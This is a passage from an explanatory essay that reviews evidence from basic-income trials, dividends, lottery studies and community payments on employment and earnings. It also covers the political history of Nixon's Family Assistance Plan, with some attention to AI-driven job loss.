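The new payment was about equal to the old benefit after tax, so a person who stayed unemployed was no richer, but one who found work kept the €560. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, measured this change with the participation tax rate, the share of a new wage that a person loses to taxes and reduced benefits. For a job paying €2,000 a month, the average rate fell from 65.5% to 42.5%, which raised a person's monthly gain from taking the job from about €690 to €1,150.

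The trial also removed the duty to look for work. It therefore changed both the reward for taking a job and the pressure to find one, which could affect employment in opposite directions.

Neither made much difference to how much people worked in the first year. Recipients worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, but the government had tightened the rules for unemployment benefit in January 2018. That change affected the two groups differently, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the basic income.

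Removing the pressure to look for work may have cancelled out the effect of the better financial reward for working, but recipients made little use of their freedom to skip job programmes. They spent almost 100 days on average in these programmes in 2017, according to *The Finnish basic income experiment*, a summary from VATT, the state research institute that employed two of the study's three economists. The programmes paid participants extra, which helps explain why they kept attending.

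Verho and colleagues think a more likely reason is that many recipients had been unemployed for a long time and lacked skills that employers wanted. A third had only basic schooling. The financial reward for working increased most at wages many of them could not earn. A stronger incentive would also do little for workers displaced by AI if no employer would hire them at those wages.

### Germany: the same change in hours, but too few people

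The German charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("my basic income") paid participants €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, using gifts from about 140,000 donors. More than two million people applied. Eligible applicants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had a personal income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. The pilot excluded anyone unemployed for more than a year.

*Basic Income Pilot Project*, a web page by DIW Berlin, which helped run the study, lists 122 recipients. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compares 107 of them with 1,580 people who received no payment. To make the small sample more informative, the researchers sorted applicants into groups of about 32 similar people and drew two recipients from each.

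The payments had no visible effect on whether people had a job. Recipients' employment was 0.3 percentage points lower, with a 95% range of about five points either way. Some recipients seem to have moved from full-time to part-time work, and average working time was 1.3 hours a week lower, though both changes could be due to chance.

The German and American results are quite compatible, even though news reports could fairly describe the German trial as finding no effect and the American trial as finding one. The estimated fall in hours is the same in both. The American fall of 4.1 percentage points in employment lies within the German range, so the German trial would probably have missed an effect of that size. In Germany, employers' total spending on a recipient's work, including taxes and social insurance, was €145 a month lower than it would otherwise have been. That is 12 cents for each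 euro of basic income, close to the American figure of 16 cents per dollar, though the German estimate is very imprecise.

The German trial also found no evidence that cash helps people move to better jobs. Recipients spent less time looking for other jobs than the comparison group did and were no more likely to change employer. However, in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found significant improvements in recipients' mental health and life satisfaction, whereas the American gains had disappeared by the second year.

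| | OpenResearch | Finland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 2020–23 | 2017–18 | 2021–24 |
| Monthly amount | $1,000 on top of other income | €560 in place of unemployment benefit | €1,200 on top of other income |
| Recipients studied | 1,000 | 2,000 | 107 |
| Who they were | Low-income adults aged 21–40 | People on minimum unemployment benefit | People aged 21–40 living alone, mostly with jobs |
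| Effect on employment | −4.1 points | +1.5 days in the first year, not significant | −0.3 points, not significant |

### More than a hundred American pilots

Most American pilots have been smaller and local. Many cities paid for theirs with federal pandemic relief, and a coalition called Mayors for a Guaranteed Income raised private money for others. Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, counted 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. These pilots paid a total of $481 million to about 41,000 people.

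Few of them can show what the money did to employment. Only 52 have published results for individuals, 35 of these assigned payments at random, and 30 of the 35 report employment. The estimates from those 30 run from a fall of 18.9 percentage points to a rise of 20. Their average depends heavily on how one treats the small pilots:

| Randomised pilots | Number | Average effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
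| Fewer than 500 recipients | 26 | +1.4 points |
| 500 recipients or more | 4 | −3.2 points |
| All, counting each pilot equally | 30 | +0.8 points |
| All, weighted by number of recipients | 30 | −0.4 points |

The second and third averages are Corinth and Mayhew's own, and the other two follow from the results they list for each pilot.

Half the pilots had 151 recipients or fewer. Suppose a pilot has 151 recipients and a comparison group of 175, and about half of each group would normally have jobs. Even if the payment had no effect, chance would often produce an employment gap of several percentage points between the groups. The 95% confidence interval around any estimate would extend about 11 points either way, so researchers could not tell a fall of four points from a rise of four.

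The results of the four large pilots are more consistent with one another. Employment fell by about 4 percentage points in Los Angeles, 4.1 in the OpenResearch trial and 5 in Compton, California, and hardly changed in Chelsea, Massachusetts. The Los Angeles pilot was the largest, with 3,202 recipients, but it relied on surveys and lost 55% of its original sample. The case that fixed payments reduce employment therefore rests mainly on the OpenResearch trial.

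Corinth and Mayhew found no sign that employment fell further in pilots where the payments raised recipients' household incomes by a larger percentage, though the increases ranged from 18% to 87%. The estimates are so noisy that a real relationship could easily go undetected. Corinth and Mayhew did find a slight tendency for employment to fall more in pilots with higher household incomes or more married participants.

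Supporters of the pilots read the evidence differently. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, covers more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The Economic Security Project is an advocacy group that has funded pilots. The memo reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programmes. It draws on randomised trials, trials without random assignment and participants' own accounts. A rise among recipients is weak evidence unless they did better than a similar group without the money. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients' employment rose by 14 points, but the comparison group's rose by 15.

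### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement reflects differences between the schemes. Chelsea's recipients got $2,700 over nine months, and OpenResearch's got $36,000 over three years. A person is unlikely to leave a job for $2,700, and a short pilot ends before the slower effects appear. The OpenResearch trial would have found a smaller fall in work if it had stopped after a year.

The pilots also differ in whether the payment replaced existing benefits or added to them. In Finland it replaced a benefit, so recipients gained nothing unless they worked, while in Illinois the law let most recipients add the money to their existing benefits. A national scheme that replaced existing programmes could therefore affect work quite differently from a pilot that adds to them.

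Age may explain part of the American result. OpenResearch reports that recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked 1.8 fewer hours a week, while those over 30 showed no significant change. Single parents also cut their hours more than other recipients. These comparisons are exploratory and are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of groups tested. Neither the OpenResearch trial nor the German one enrolled anyone over 40, so they cannot show whether a guaranteed income leads older people to retire early, as it may have in Seattle and Denver.

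The pandemic complicates the results of all 30 American trials, which ran at least partly during it or soon afterwards. For the last six months of 2021, the federal government paid a low-income mother with two children under six up to $600 a month through the child tax credit, whether or not she was in a pilot. Another $500 from a city might have mattered less to her than in an ordinary year. But some people may have felt freer to stay at home while the virus was spreading. Corinth and Mayhew found no clear pattern by date. The pandemic is less of a problem for the OpenResearch results, which mostly reflect 2022 and 2023, after vaccines were widely available.

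Dropout is a more serious problem in the small pilots, which lost 37% of their participants on average where the rate is known. For example, a pilot might have two groups of 100, each with 50 people in work. In the payment group, 40 of the employed and 30 of the unemployed answer the final survey. In the comparison group, 35 of each answer. Employment then appears to be 57% among recipients and 50% in the comparison group, even though the payments had no effect on it. If more of the employed recipients had dropped out than the unemployed ones, employment would instead appear lower among recipients.

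Pilots define employment differently. A few counted unpaid care at home as a job, so a parent who left paid work to look after a child would still count as employed. Corinth and Mayhew excluded unpaid care where they could, but the published figures from Baltimore's pilot did not separate it from paid work.

### Lost output, or time that people wanted?

The most important dispute about the OpenResearch trial is over how to value the work that recipients gave up. One view is that giving it up was a loss. The libertarian magazine Reason stressed the lost work and quoted Vivalt, who called the fall in household income "a pretty substantial effect". If each dollar paid reduces a household's other income by 28 cents, it raises the household's total income by only 72 cents, so a government has to spend $1.39 to raise that income by $1. The extra free time did not lead to better jobs, more qualifications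 or more care for children, any of which might have made up for the loss later.

That is still far less than the $3 Burtless calculated for couples in Seattle and Denver. The absence of a benefit-reduction rate probably helped, but the trials differ in too many ways to credit it with the whole improvement.

On the other view, recipients used the money to get something they wanted, time away from work. Vivalt and colleagues make this point themselves, arguing that policymakers should take seriously how much recipients value that time. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, which means judging what people value by what they give up to get it.

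The argument is stronger here than for the NIT trials. Under an NIT with a 50% rate, a person who gave up $100 of wages lost only $50, so the time off might have been worth as little as $50 to them. An OpenResearch recipient who gave up $100 of wages lost nearly all of it, so the time must have seemed worth almost $100. Taxpayers lost only the tax on those wages, which Vivalt and colleagues put at about 4 cents per dollar transferred. The comparable loss in Germany, where taxes and social insurance contributions are higher, was about 8 cents per euro.

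Revealed preference also has weaknesses. Recipients had more free time in the third year than in the first, but they no longer reported being more satisfied than the comparison group. They may have become used to a better life, in which case the fading of that difference is weak evidence of whether they would want to give it up. They may also have underestimated how much time out of work would harm their careers. The long-term losses in Seattle and Denver are a reason to worry about this. The researchers have asked participants for permission to follow their records for 30 years.

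Which view is right depends on the purpose of the payment. Lost earnings matter most if the aim is to reduce poverty. If the money is a share of what machines produce, there is less reason to object when people use part of it to work less, provided that the economy can spare their work, which it cannot yet do.

### What the pilots could not test

Every pilot ended on a date that recipients knew in advance. As in the NIT trials, people should in theory respond less to a temporary payment than to a permanent one. A temporary program can also encourage people to take time off while doing so loses them less income, but this incentive hardly arises when the payment does not depend on earnings.

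The theory assumes that people plan ahead. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that a careful planner would have saved about 90% of the money and spent only $95 more a month. Since recipients saved almost nothing, they may have reacted much as they would to a permanent payment of the same size, at least in the short run. But some choices, such as retiring at 55 or training for a career that pays badly, make sense only if the payments are permanent.

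The pilots also did not raise taxes on anyone's wages to fund the payments. Donors funded the German payments, and charities distributed the American ones. Under a national scheme, a worker who received $12,000 and paid $12,000 more in income tax would be no richer but would keep less of each extra dollar earned, a reason to work less that no pilot recipient faced. Taxes on capital would avoid this problem, but the pilots did not test those either.

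The job market was also very different from the one Altman had worried about. Low-income workers' wages were rising quickly during the OpenResearch trial, and the comparison group's employment rose by 15 percentage points. A recipient who took an extra month to find a job could reasonably expect to find one. If AI had sharply reduced the demand for labour, many people would have no job to leave, and the payment would replace a wage instead of adding to it. If a worker did quit, someone else might take the job, so total employment would hardly fall. But $1,000 a month equalled only 40% of the average participant's household income, so it would not make up for losing all of that income.

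## Permanent payments, windfalls and payments to whole communities

Most of the trials and pilots paid scattered households for a few years, so they could not show how people respond to a permanent payment, which should reduce work more than a temporary one. They also could not show the wider effects of paying everyone in a town or state. Shops sell more and may hire, employers who lose staff may raise wages, and people may find it easier to work less when their neighbours do too. Studies of dividends, lottery prizes and payments to whole communities offer some evidence on both points.

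### Alaska and the state built for comparison

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. In 2026 dollars, the payment has ranged from about $1,040 a person in 1984 to about $3,800 in 2022, according to *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026). It does not shrink as people earn more. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) puts the average household's dividends at about $3,900 a year in 2010 dollars. At 3% interest, a lifetime of such payments is worth about $119,000.

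Because everyone in Alaska qualifies for the dividend, the state has no comparison group of its own. Jones and Marinescu therefore built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble Alaska between 1977 and 1981 in its employment rate and its residents' age, sex, schooling and industries. For employment, only Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota had a positive weight. Before the dividend, 63.9% of people aged 16 or over had jobs in both the real and the synthetic Alaska, so any later gap could be the dividend's effect.

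From 1982 to 2014, employment in Alaska averaged 0.1 percentage points higher than the estimate for an Alaska without the dividend, with a 95% range from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 higher. The share of residents working part-time rose by 1.8 points, from about 10%, and married women seem to account for most of the rise. Jones and Marinescu then repeated the comparison about 1,800 times, pretending that the dividend had begun in another state or another year. About 94% of these tests produced a larger employment gap than Alaska's, but only 2% produced a larger gap in part-time work.

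The part-time result is still sensitive to the choice of comparison states. When Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with the same mix of states for both outcomes, the rise in part-time work shrank to 1.1 points, which could be chance, and employment rose by 3.2 points. When they compared Alaska with Washington alone, the part-time effect was close to zero. None of these versions shows a fall in employment, but they all rely on a single event with five years of data before it, as *Control VAR* (2025) points out. Alaska had also abolished its income tax in 1980, which could have encouraged work and hidden a fall caused by the dividend. Jones and Marinescu found no sign that the tax change affected employment, but they could examine only two years.

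Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina also receive a lasting payment, a share of their casino's profits. In a 2010 study that Jones and Marinescu cite, Randall Akee and co-authors found that the payments had no effect on how much people worked. But the casino also hired people, which could have hidden a reduction in work.

### Lottery winners

Lotteries provide a cleaner test of the effects of lasting wealth because chance decides who wins. A large prize can add to a household's income for life, and one winner hardly affects the local economy.

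Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that Swedish lottery winners' earnings fell immediately and stayed lower. The fall was modest and similar across sexes, ages and education levels. Using a model fitted to these results, they estimated that each extra dollar reduces a 20-year-old's lifetime earnings by 17 cents and a 60-year-old's by 4 cents, presumably because the older winner has fewer working years left. The average reduction was 11 cents in a 2015 version of the study.

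The American estimate is much larger. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (2024), Golosov, Graber and colleagues found that each extra dollar of unearned income in a given period reduced a household's earnings by about 50 cents. The household also paid 10 cents less tax on its earnings, so its spending rose by 60 cents. Households with higher incomes cut their earnings by more. A draft of the paper concluded that a universal basic income (UBI) "will have a large effect on earnings and tax rates", a passage that the economist Greg Mankiw highlighted in his blog post *Income effects on labor supply* (2021).

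Part of the difference between the two countries comes from how the researchers measured lost earnings. Suppose a 45-year-old wins $400,000 and, ignoring interest, spreads it over 40 years, which adds $10,000 a year. If the household then earns $5,000 a year less until the winner retires at 65, it loses 50 cents of earnings for each dollar of extra income in those years. Over a lifetime it loses $100,000, or only 25 cents per dollar of the prize, because the winner has no earnings to give up in retirement. The Swedish model also covers an individual, while the American figure includes a spouse's earnings. The rest may come from differences in who plays each lottery, or in each country's taxes and benefits.

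| Source of the money | What the researchers measured | Earnings lost per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish lotteries | One person's earnings over a lifetime | 17 cents at age 20, falling to 4 cents at 60 |
| US lotteries | A household's earnings in the same period | About 50 cents |
| OpenResearch trial, three years | A household's other income in the same period | 28 cents |
| Alaska's dividend | Employment and part-time work | No reliable estimate |
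| Cherokee casino payments | Labour supply | No effect found |

The American lottery figure is the better comparison for the OpenResearch trial because both measure a household's lost earnings in the same period. It suggests that a permanent payment could reduce earnings by nearly twice as much per dollar as a three-year pilot. But the difference may not be due to permanence, because the trial enrolled only people on low incomes, while the lottery figure includes better-off households, whose earnings fell more.

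### Why Alaska and the lotteries can both be right

The Alaskan evidence covers employment, while the lottery evidence mainly covers earnings. A worker who moves from full-time to part-time earns less but still counts as employed. Jones and Marinescu did not estimate the dividend's effect on earnings because no mix of other states matched Alaska's hourly pay before 1982. Dividends averaged about 7% of Alaskans' labour income. If each dollar of dividend reduced earnings by 11 cents, total earnings would fall by about 0.8%, and if it reduced them by 50 cents, by about 3.6%. Shorter hours could cause either fall without anyone leaving work.

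The employment figures do not contradict the lotteries either. Jones and Marinescu calculate that the dividend would reduce employment by 1.7 points if Alaskans responded as Swedish lottery winners did, which is well within the range of uncertainty around their own estimate. Alaska's experience therefore rules out a mass exit from work at this level of payment, but not a response as large as the Swedish one.

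In 2018 Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn estimated how Alaskans' working hours changed with their family's dividend income, which varies by year and family size. They found that more dividend income led people to work less. Jones and Marinescu say their own result differs because such comparisons leave out anything that affects all Alaskans at once, including the extra spending in local shops.

### How local spending can replace lost work

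Jones and Marinescu estimate the effect of that spending by multiplying four numbers:

jobs added per person = dividend × share spent × share of spending that stays in the state × jobs per dollar

For every 100 Alaskans, the dividend averaged $149,500 a year. If people spend half of it, and 69% of that spending stays in Alaska, local businesses receive about $51,600. Research on government spending suggests that $100,000 of spending supports about 1.9 jobs, so this amount supports about one. The income effect leads 1.7 people to stop working. On these assumptions, local demand makes up for more than half of the reduction in employment, leaving a net loss of 0.7 jobs per 100 people.

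If this explanation is right, businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, should do better than those that sell elsewhere. Jones and Marinescu found that employment barely changed in the first group and fell 4.8 points in the second. But their comparison states matched Alaska very poorly on these measures, worse than in 99% of the false starts, so this is only weak evidence.

The assumed 1.9 jobs per $100,000 may also be too high for normal times. It is based partly on the American stimulus of 2009, when many people were looking for work and firms could easily expand. In a tight labour market, more of the extra spending would go into higher prices and wages.

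The effect of payments also depends on where the money comes from. Alaska's fund invests around the world, so much of the dividend is new money for the state's economy. A national government that taxed its own residents to pay a UBI would reduce the taxpayers' spending while raising the recipients'. Total demand would rise only if recipients spent more of each dollar than the taxpayers would have.

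### Dauphin, the town where anyone could join

Besides its Winnipeg sample, the Manitoba trial of the 1970s offered a guaranteed income to every household in Dauphin, a rural town of just under 9,000 people. According to *Basic Income in a Small Town* (Calnitsky and Latner, 2017), a family of four with no other income could receive C$19,500 a year in 2014 prices, about half the median household income. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar the family earned. Between 18% and 20% of residents took part at some point.

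To separate the effect of the money from the effect of living in such a town, Calnitsky and Latner compared 147 participating households in Dauphin with two other groups in rural Manitoba. One was 45 scattered households with the same guarantee, and the other was 100 households without it. They counted a household as working in any month when it had wages:

| | Before | During | Change in points |
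|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 79.0% | 75.7% | −3.4 |
| Guarantee, scattered households | 78.0% | 66.4% | −11.6 |
| Guarantee, Dauphin | 75.3% | 60.6% | −14.7 |

Labour market participation fell by 11.3 percentage points more in Dauphin than among households without the guarantee, and by 3.1 points more than among the scattered households that had it. Calnitsky and Latner attribute the second difference to community effects. People may have felt freer to stop working once their neighbours could too. Participants in the programme seem to have felt accepted, since 93% said they were never embarrassed or uncomfortable with people outside it.

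However, the community effect could easily be chance, even by the published margins of error. Among 45 households, 3.1 points is only one or two households. The true margins are also wider than the published ones, which are about what one would get by treating each month of a household's records as separate evidence. A household without wages in March probably had none in April either.

The overall fall of 11.3 points may also overstate the guarantee's effect. In Dauphin, 39% of households were in the over-50 group, compared with 13% of those without a guarantee, so more people there were likely to retire anyway. They also chose whether to apply, and some may have done so because they were already losing work. One 58-year-old woman said she was joining because her employer was going out of business.

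Employers' survey answers suggest that payments to a whole town can also affect local wages and hiring. *When Poverty Disappears* (Calnitsky, 2016) uses surveys that the organisers sent to businesses in Dauphin and seven other towns before the payments began and again about nine months into the programme. The median wage in Dauphin's job advertisements rose by 22%, but it did not change in the other towns. The share of Dauphin firms that had received job applications in the previous four months fell from 54% to 42%, and the share that had hired nobody rose from 56% to 73%. Neither share changed much in the other towns.

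Wages rose while applications and hiring fell, which suggests that workers had become harder to find. Rising wages alone could also mean that residents were spending more and firms wanted more staff. Higher pay would draw some people back to work, an effect that a trial with scattered recipients cannot detect. But only about a fifth of firms replied, and the ones that replied may have differed between the two surveys.

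### Did the guarantee keep people out of hospital?

Dauphin is best known for a claim about health made by Forget (2011). *The Town with No Poverty* compared residents' medical records with those of similar people elsewhere in the province and reported that hospital stays had fallen by 8.5% relative to the comparison group. Forget also found that more teenagers stayed in school until grade 12. Since only about a third of families qualified for payments, and many of the payments were small, she suggested that the guarantee had reduced stress even among people who never claimed it, because they knew it was available.

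The hospital result has not held up. In *A Reanalysis of "The Town with No Poverty"* (2022), the economist David Green showed that Dauphin's hospital use was already falling towards the comparison group's level before the payments started. On that trend, the gap would have closed by about 1979 or 1980 without them. The original analysis also counted the years up to 1985 as part of the treatment period, although the payments ended in 1979. Green noted in a 2021 draft that the largest relative falls came after the guarantee had ended and could no longer reassure people.

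During the payment years, hospital use was, if anything, above its earlier trend. Some people may have used the money to take time off work for treatment they had been putting off, so higher use doesn't necessarily mean that people were sicker. Either way, the Dauphin results don't support the hope that a guaranteed income would partly pay for itself through lower health spending. Green's reanalysis did not cover the finding about schooling.

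### Kenya: the same money with different promises

The largest trial of payments to whole communities is in rural Kenya, where the American charity GiveDirectly began paying adults in about 200 villages in 2018. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* gives the full sample, including villages without payments, as 14,474 households in 295 villages. The researchers assigned the paid villages to three plans:

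| Plan | Payment per adult | Received after two years | Total promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | $22.50 a month for 12 years | $540 | $3,240 |
| Short-term | $22.50 a month for 2 years | $540 | $540 |
| Lump sum | About $500 at once | About $500 | About $500 |

After two years, people on the two monthly plans had received the same amount, so any difference between them should reflect what they expected to receive later. Villages on the long-term plan did noticeably better than those on the other. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) found that the long-term villages had more businesses and higher revenues and profits than villages without payments, mostly outside farming. People did not work less overall, but they moved from wage jobs to self-employment. This is the best evidence that a long promise changes behaviour, in this case by leading people to invest.

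Lump sums had effects at least as large as those of the long-term plan, although they were worth less than a sixth of what it promised. Banerjee and colleagues think the results reflect how hard it is for poor households to save and borrow. Opening a shop takes a large sum at the start, which a lump sum provides immediately. People who know their income will continue can afford to save for one, while those whose payments are about to end have more reason to keep their money in reserve. Andrew Zeitlin, a Georgetown University economist who was not involved, called the study "well-executed" in OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023).

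New businesses can find customers among neighbours who have more money to spend. A separate Kenyan trial, cited by Jones and Marinescu, measured this effect more directly. It found that payments equal to 15% of the local economy raised local output by about $2.60 for each dollar paid out, with no fall in employment. The main danger is that the payments raise prices instead of output. In the GiveDirectly trial, researchers found no clear change in prices at nearby markets but could not rule out a meaningful rise, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*.

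### If firms no longer need to hire

The Kenyan results probably apply least to rich countries. A few hundred dollars can start a business in a Kenyan village, and foreign donors funded the payments. In Illinois and Texas, where starting a business usually costs far more, $1,000 a month produced no detectable increase in new businesses. AI may make some businesses cheaper to start, but established competitors would have the same tools.

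Alaska is a closer model for a national dividend, but dividend spending creates offsetting demand for workers only if firms hire when sales rise. Suppose AI halves the number of jobs supported by each $100,000 of sales, from 1.9 to 0.95, and the share of spending that stays in the state falls from 69% to 40% because people buy more from distant software companies. The same dividends would then support about 0.3 jobs per 100 people instead of one. Local businesses could still sell more, but most of the gain would go to their owners and suppliers.

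Employers might also respond differently to a shortage of workers. Firms in Dauphin offered higher wages, but a firm that can automate the job could do that instead, and higher wages make automation more attractive. If machines can fill the jobs people leave, though, the economy loses less output than it would have in Dauphin.

Demand for human work would last longest where machines remain poor substitutes or customers prefer a person, as they may in child care, nursing or live music. A dividend would support more jobs if people spent it on those services rather than on goods from an automated warehouse. It would also support more jobs if the government funded it by taxing people who would otherwise have saved the money or spent it abroad, as the owners of large AI firms might.

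## What happened when income guarantees reached legislatures and voters

The United States came closest to enacting an income guarantee between 1969 and 1972, when the House of Representatives twice passed a negative income tax (NIT) for families with children. President Richard Nixon had proposed it as the Family Assistance Plan. The Senate never passed it.

### What Nixon proposed

In his *Special Message to the Congress on Reform of the Nation's Welfare System* (1969), Nixon offered $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income. That was less than half the poverty line, then about $3,700. The family could keep its first $720 of earnings in full and would lose 50 cents of the payment for each dollar after that:

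payment = $1,600 − 50% × (earnings − $720)

A family earning $2,000 would have received $960, for a total of $2,960. The payment would have ended at earnings of $3,920.

The existing programme, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, mainly supported single mothers. No state used it to help a family whose father worked full time, however little he earned. Average payments to a family of four ranged from $39 a month in the lowest-paying state to $263 in the highest. Nixon's plan would have paid such a family $133 a month, raising payments in 20 states. The other 30 already paid more and would have had to make up the difference. He estimated the extra federal cost at $4 billion in the first year, including $600 million for training and child care.

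The plan left out single adults and couples without children. Parents who could work would have to register for a job or training, except mothers of children below school age. A parent who refused would lose part of the payment, but the rest of the family would keep its share.

People disagreed from the start about what to call the plan. Guerra-Pujol's legislative history, *Guaranteed Income* (2020), describes it as unconditional, which the work rule contradicts. Nixon denied that it was a guaranteed income, since a guarantee for everyone would make the industrious pay for "the leisure of the lazy". He preferred "workfare". In practice, the plan still guaranteed an income, because the penalty for refusing work was at first only $300 a year. A family of four whose father turned down every job could still have collected $1,300.

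### Through the House

The bill went first to the House Ways and Means Committee. Its chairman, the Arkansas Democrat Wilbur Mills, had strong doubts about the bill in November 1969, but by the following spring he was steering it through the House. A commission appointed by Lyndon Johnson had meanwhile recommended a similar plan with a guarantee of $2,400, which made it easier for Democrats to support a Republican president's bill. Mills had also rewritten the bill to his liking, so that families would keep food stamps and the federal government would pay 30% of what states spent to top up the basic payment.

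Mills ended public hearings after a month, finished the bill behind closed doors and won his committee's approval by 21 votes to 3. He then narrowly persuaded the House to forbid amendments, by 205 to 183. This stopped some members from stripping the bill down and others from raising the $1,600. The House passed it on 16 April 1970 by 243 to 155.

Members from the eleven states of the old Confederacy voted 79 to 17 against, while all other members voted 226 to 76 in favour. Benefits were lowest in the South, so its poor families had the most to gain. In the lowest-paying state, the plan would have more than tripled the average payment. The sociologist Jill Quadagno later argued that these gains were why southern members opposed the plan, because the money would have weakened southern employers' hold over poorly paid Black workers.

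### Too generous and too small

The bill then went to the Senate Finance Committee, whose chairman, Russell Long of Louisiana, opposed it. On the second day of hearings, Senator John Williams, a Delaware Republican, pointed out that some families could lose money by earning more. The plan itself reduced payments by only 50 cents for each extra dollar earned, but poor families could also receive free medical care, food stamps and public housing. Some of these benefits stopped completely at a certain income. For example, a mother who earned an extra $500 could lose $250 of her cash payment and medical cover worth $400, leaving her $150 worse off.

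Guerra-Pujol calls Williams's calculations flawed, but the problem was real. Congress could reduce the other benefits gradually as income rose, which would cost more and extend them to more families, or abolish them, which Democrats would not accept. Long asked, "Why don't we junk the whole thing and start all over again?" He suspended the hearings on the third day. The administration returned in June with more food stamps, a $500 penalty for refusing work and a plan for health insurance for poor families. Long judged the new version worse and more expensive.

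Conservatives who had encouraged the idea now abandoned it. Milton Friedman, the economist who had popularised the NIT, wrote in Newsweek that it made sense only if it replaced other programmes. The columnist William F. Buckley withdrew his support for much the same reason. Another columnist, James Kilpatrick, warned that the number of people on welfare would rise from 9.6 million to nearly 22 million.

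Critics on the left said $1,600 was too little to live on. Senator Fred Harris of Oklahoma supported a guaranteed income in principle but voted against this one. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented welfare recipients, demanded $5,500 for a family of four. If Nixon's other rules had stayed the same, a guarantee of that size would have paid families earning up to about $11,700, well above the median family income of the time. Any increase large enough to win over the left would have confirmed the right's fears about the cost.

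The committee rejected the bill on 20 November 1970 by 10 votes to 6. The votes did not reliably reflect what senators wanted. Those who thought the plan too small voted with those who wanted no plan, and Long, voting last, supported the bill because he knew it had already lost. Nixon publicly backed a proposal by Senator Abraham Ribicoff to test the plan for a year, but according to a July diary entry by his chief of staff, he privately wanted it to fail ("don't let it pass, can't afford it") and Democrats to take the blame.

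Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the White House adviser who had done most to promote the plan, believed that at least 60 of the 100 senators would have voted for it on the floor. Ribicoff and a Republican colleague tried to attach the plan to a Social Security bill in December, but a filibuster over foreign aid used up the time.

Mills tried again in 1971 with H.R. 1, a bill that also raised Social Security benefits. Time's *The Congress The Nixon and Mills Bill* puts the new guarantee for a family of four at $2,400. Most of the increase replaced food stamps, and families would lose 67 cents of each extra dollar earned instead of 50. House support for family assistance slipped from 61% for the earlier bill to 56%, measured by the vote on a motion to remove it from H.R. 1. That motion failed by 187 to 234, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > House > Vote 99*. The House passed the full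 bill by a wider margin, 288 to 132, but that vote also covered the Social Security increase.

In the Senate, Long (1971) argued in *Welfare Reform or Is It* that the plan would double the welfare rolls at the start and prepare the way for doubling them again. His committee rejected the family payments for a second time in 1972. By then, according to the historian Michelmore, Nixon's own administration had disowned the plan.

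### What passed instead

In *Social Security Amendments of 1972* (1972), a statement prepared for the Senate debate, the Senate Finance Committee supported a guaranteed income for old, blind and disabled people but rejected a basic income for families with a parent who could work. Congress took the same position in the final bill, which the House accepted by 305 to 1 and the Senate by 61 to 0 (Ball, 1973, *Social Security Amendments of 1972*).

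The result was Supplemental Security Income, which replaced a patchwork of state programmes. The 1972 law guaranteed $130 a month to a single person and $195 to a couple, and Congress raised these amounts to $140 and $210 before payments began in January 1974. Recipients lose 50 cents for each dollar they earn above a small allowance, so the programme is a negative income tax for people who are not expected to work much.

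Supplemental Security Income has lasted for more than half a century, and its history shows how much the detailed rules matter. Congress soon linked the payments to prices, as it had done for Social Security in 1972, so they have roughly kept their purchasing power. It did not link the limit on recipients' savings to prices. That limit has been $2,000 for a single person since 1989, although prices have more than doubled since then.

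In 1975 Congress created the Earned Income Tax Credit, an idea that Long himself had promoted. At first it paid working parents 10% of their earnings up to $4,000 and then shrank to nothing at $8,000:

| Family's earnings | Family Assistance Plan, 1969 version | Earned Income Tax Credit, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,600 | $0 |
| $2,000 | $960 | $200 |
| $4,000 | $0 | $400 |
| $6,000 | $0 | $200 |
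| $8,000 | $0 | $0 |

Prices rose by nearly half between 1969 and 1975, so the credit was worth even less than its dollar amount suggests. Congress has since expanded it many times, and by 2025 it paid more than $8,000 a year to some families with three or more children. A parent with no earnings still gets nothing, so a parent put out of work by AI would lose the credit as well as the wage.

### Why the plan failed

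Guerra-Pujol mostly blames Long, who delayed the bill until the session ran out and gave dozens of witnesses the chance to criticize it. This explains where the plan failed, but not why no committee member spoke up for it in the hearings or why the committee rejected it again two years later.

Moynihan emphasised party politics in his 1973 book, *The Politics of a Guaranteed Income*. Democrats had little reason to let a Republican president do more for the poor than they had, and he thought that liberals who held out for a larger guarantee had wasted the best chance they would get. He was defending his own project, but the 10–6 result partly supports him, since it would have been a tie if two opponents had changed sides.

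Steensland (2006) argues in *Cultural categories and the American welfare state* that American policy sorts poor people by how deserving they seem. It treats low-paid workers and people too old or ill to work as more deserving than jobless adults who could work. Nixon's plan put low-paid workers and welfare recipients into the same programme. Opponents could therefore attack it for rewarding idleness, and the workers who stood to gain risked sharing the stigma of welfare.

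This fits what Congress did next, since both programmes it enacted kept the categories separate. But a simpler theory, that senators worried only about the labour response, also fits, because paying old and disabled people can hardly reduce how much they work, and the tax credit pays people more when they enter work. Steensland's account also doesn't easily explain why the House passed the plan twice even though it mixed the categories.

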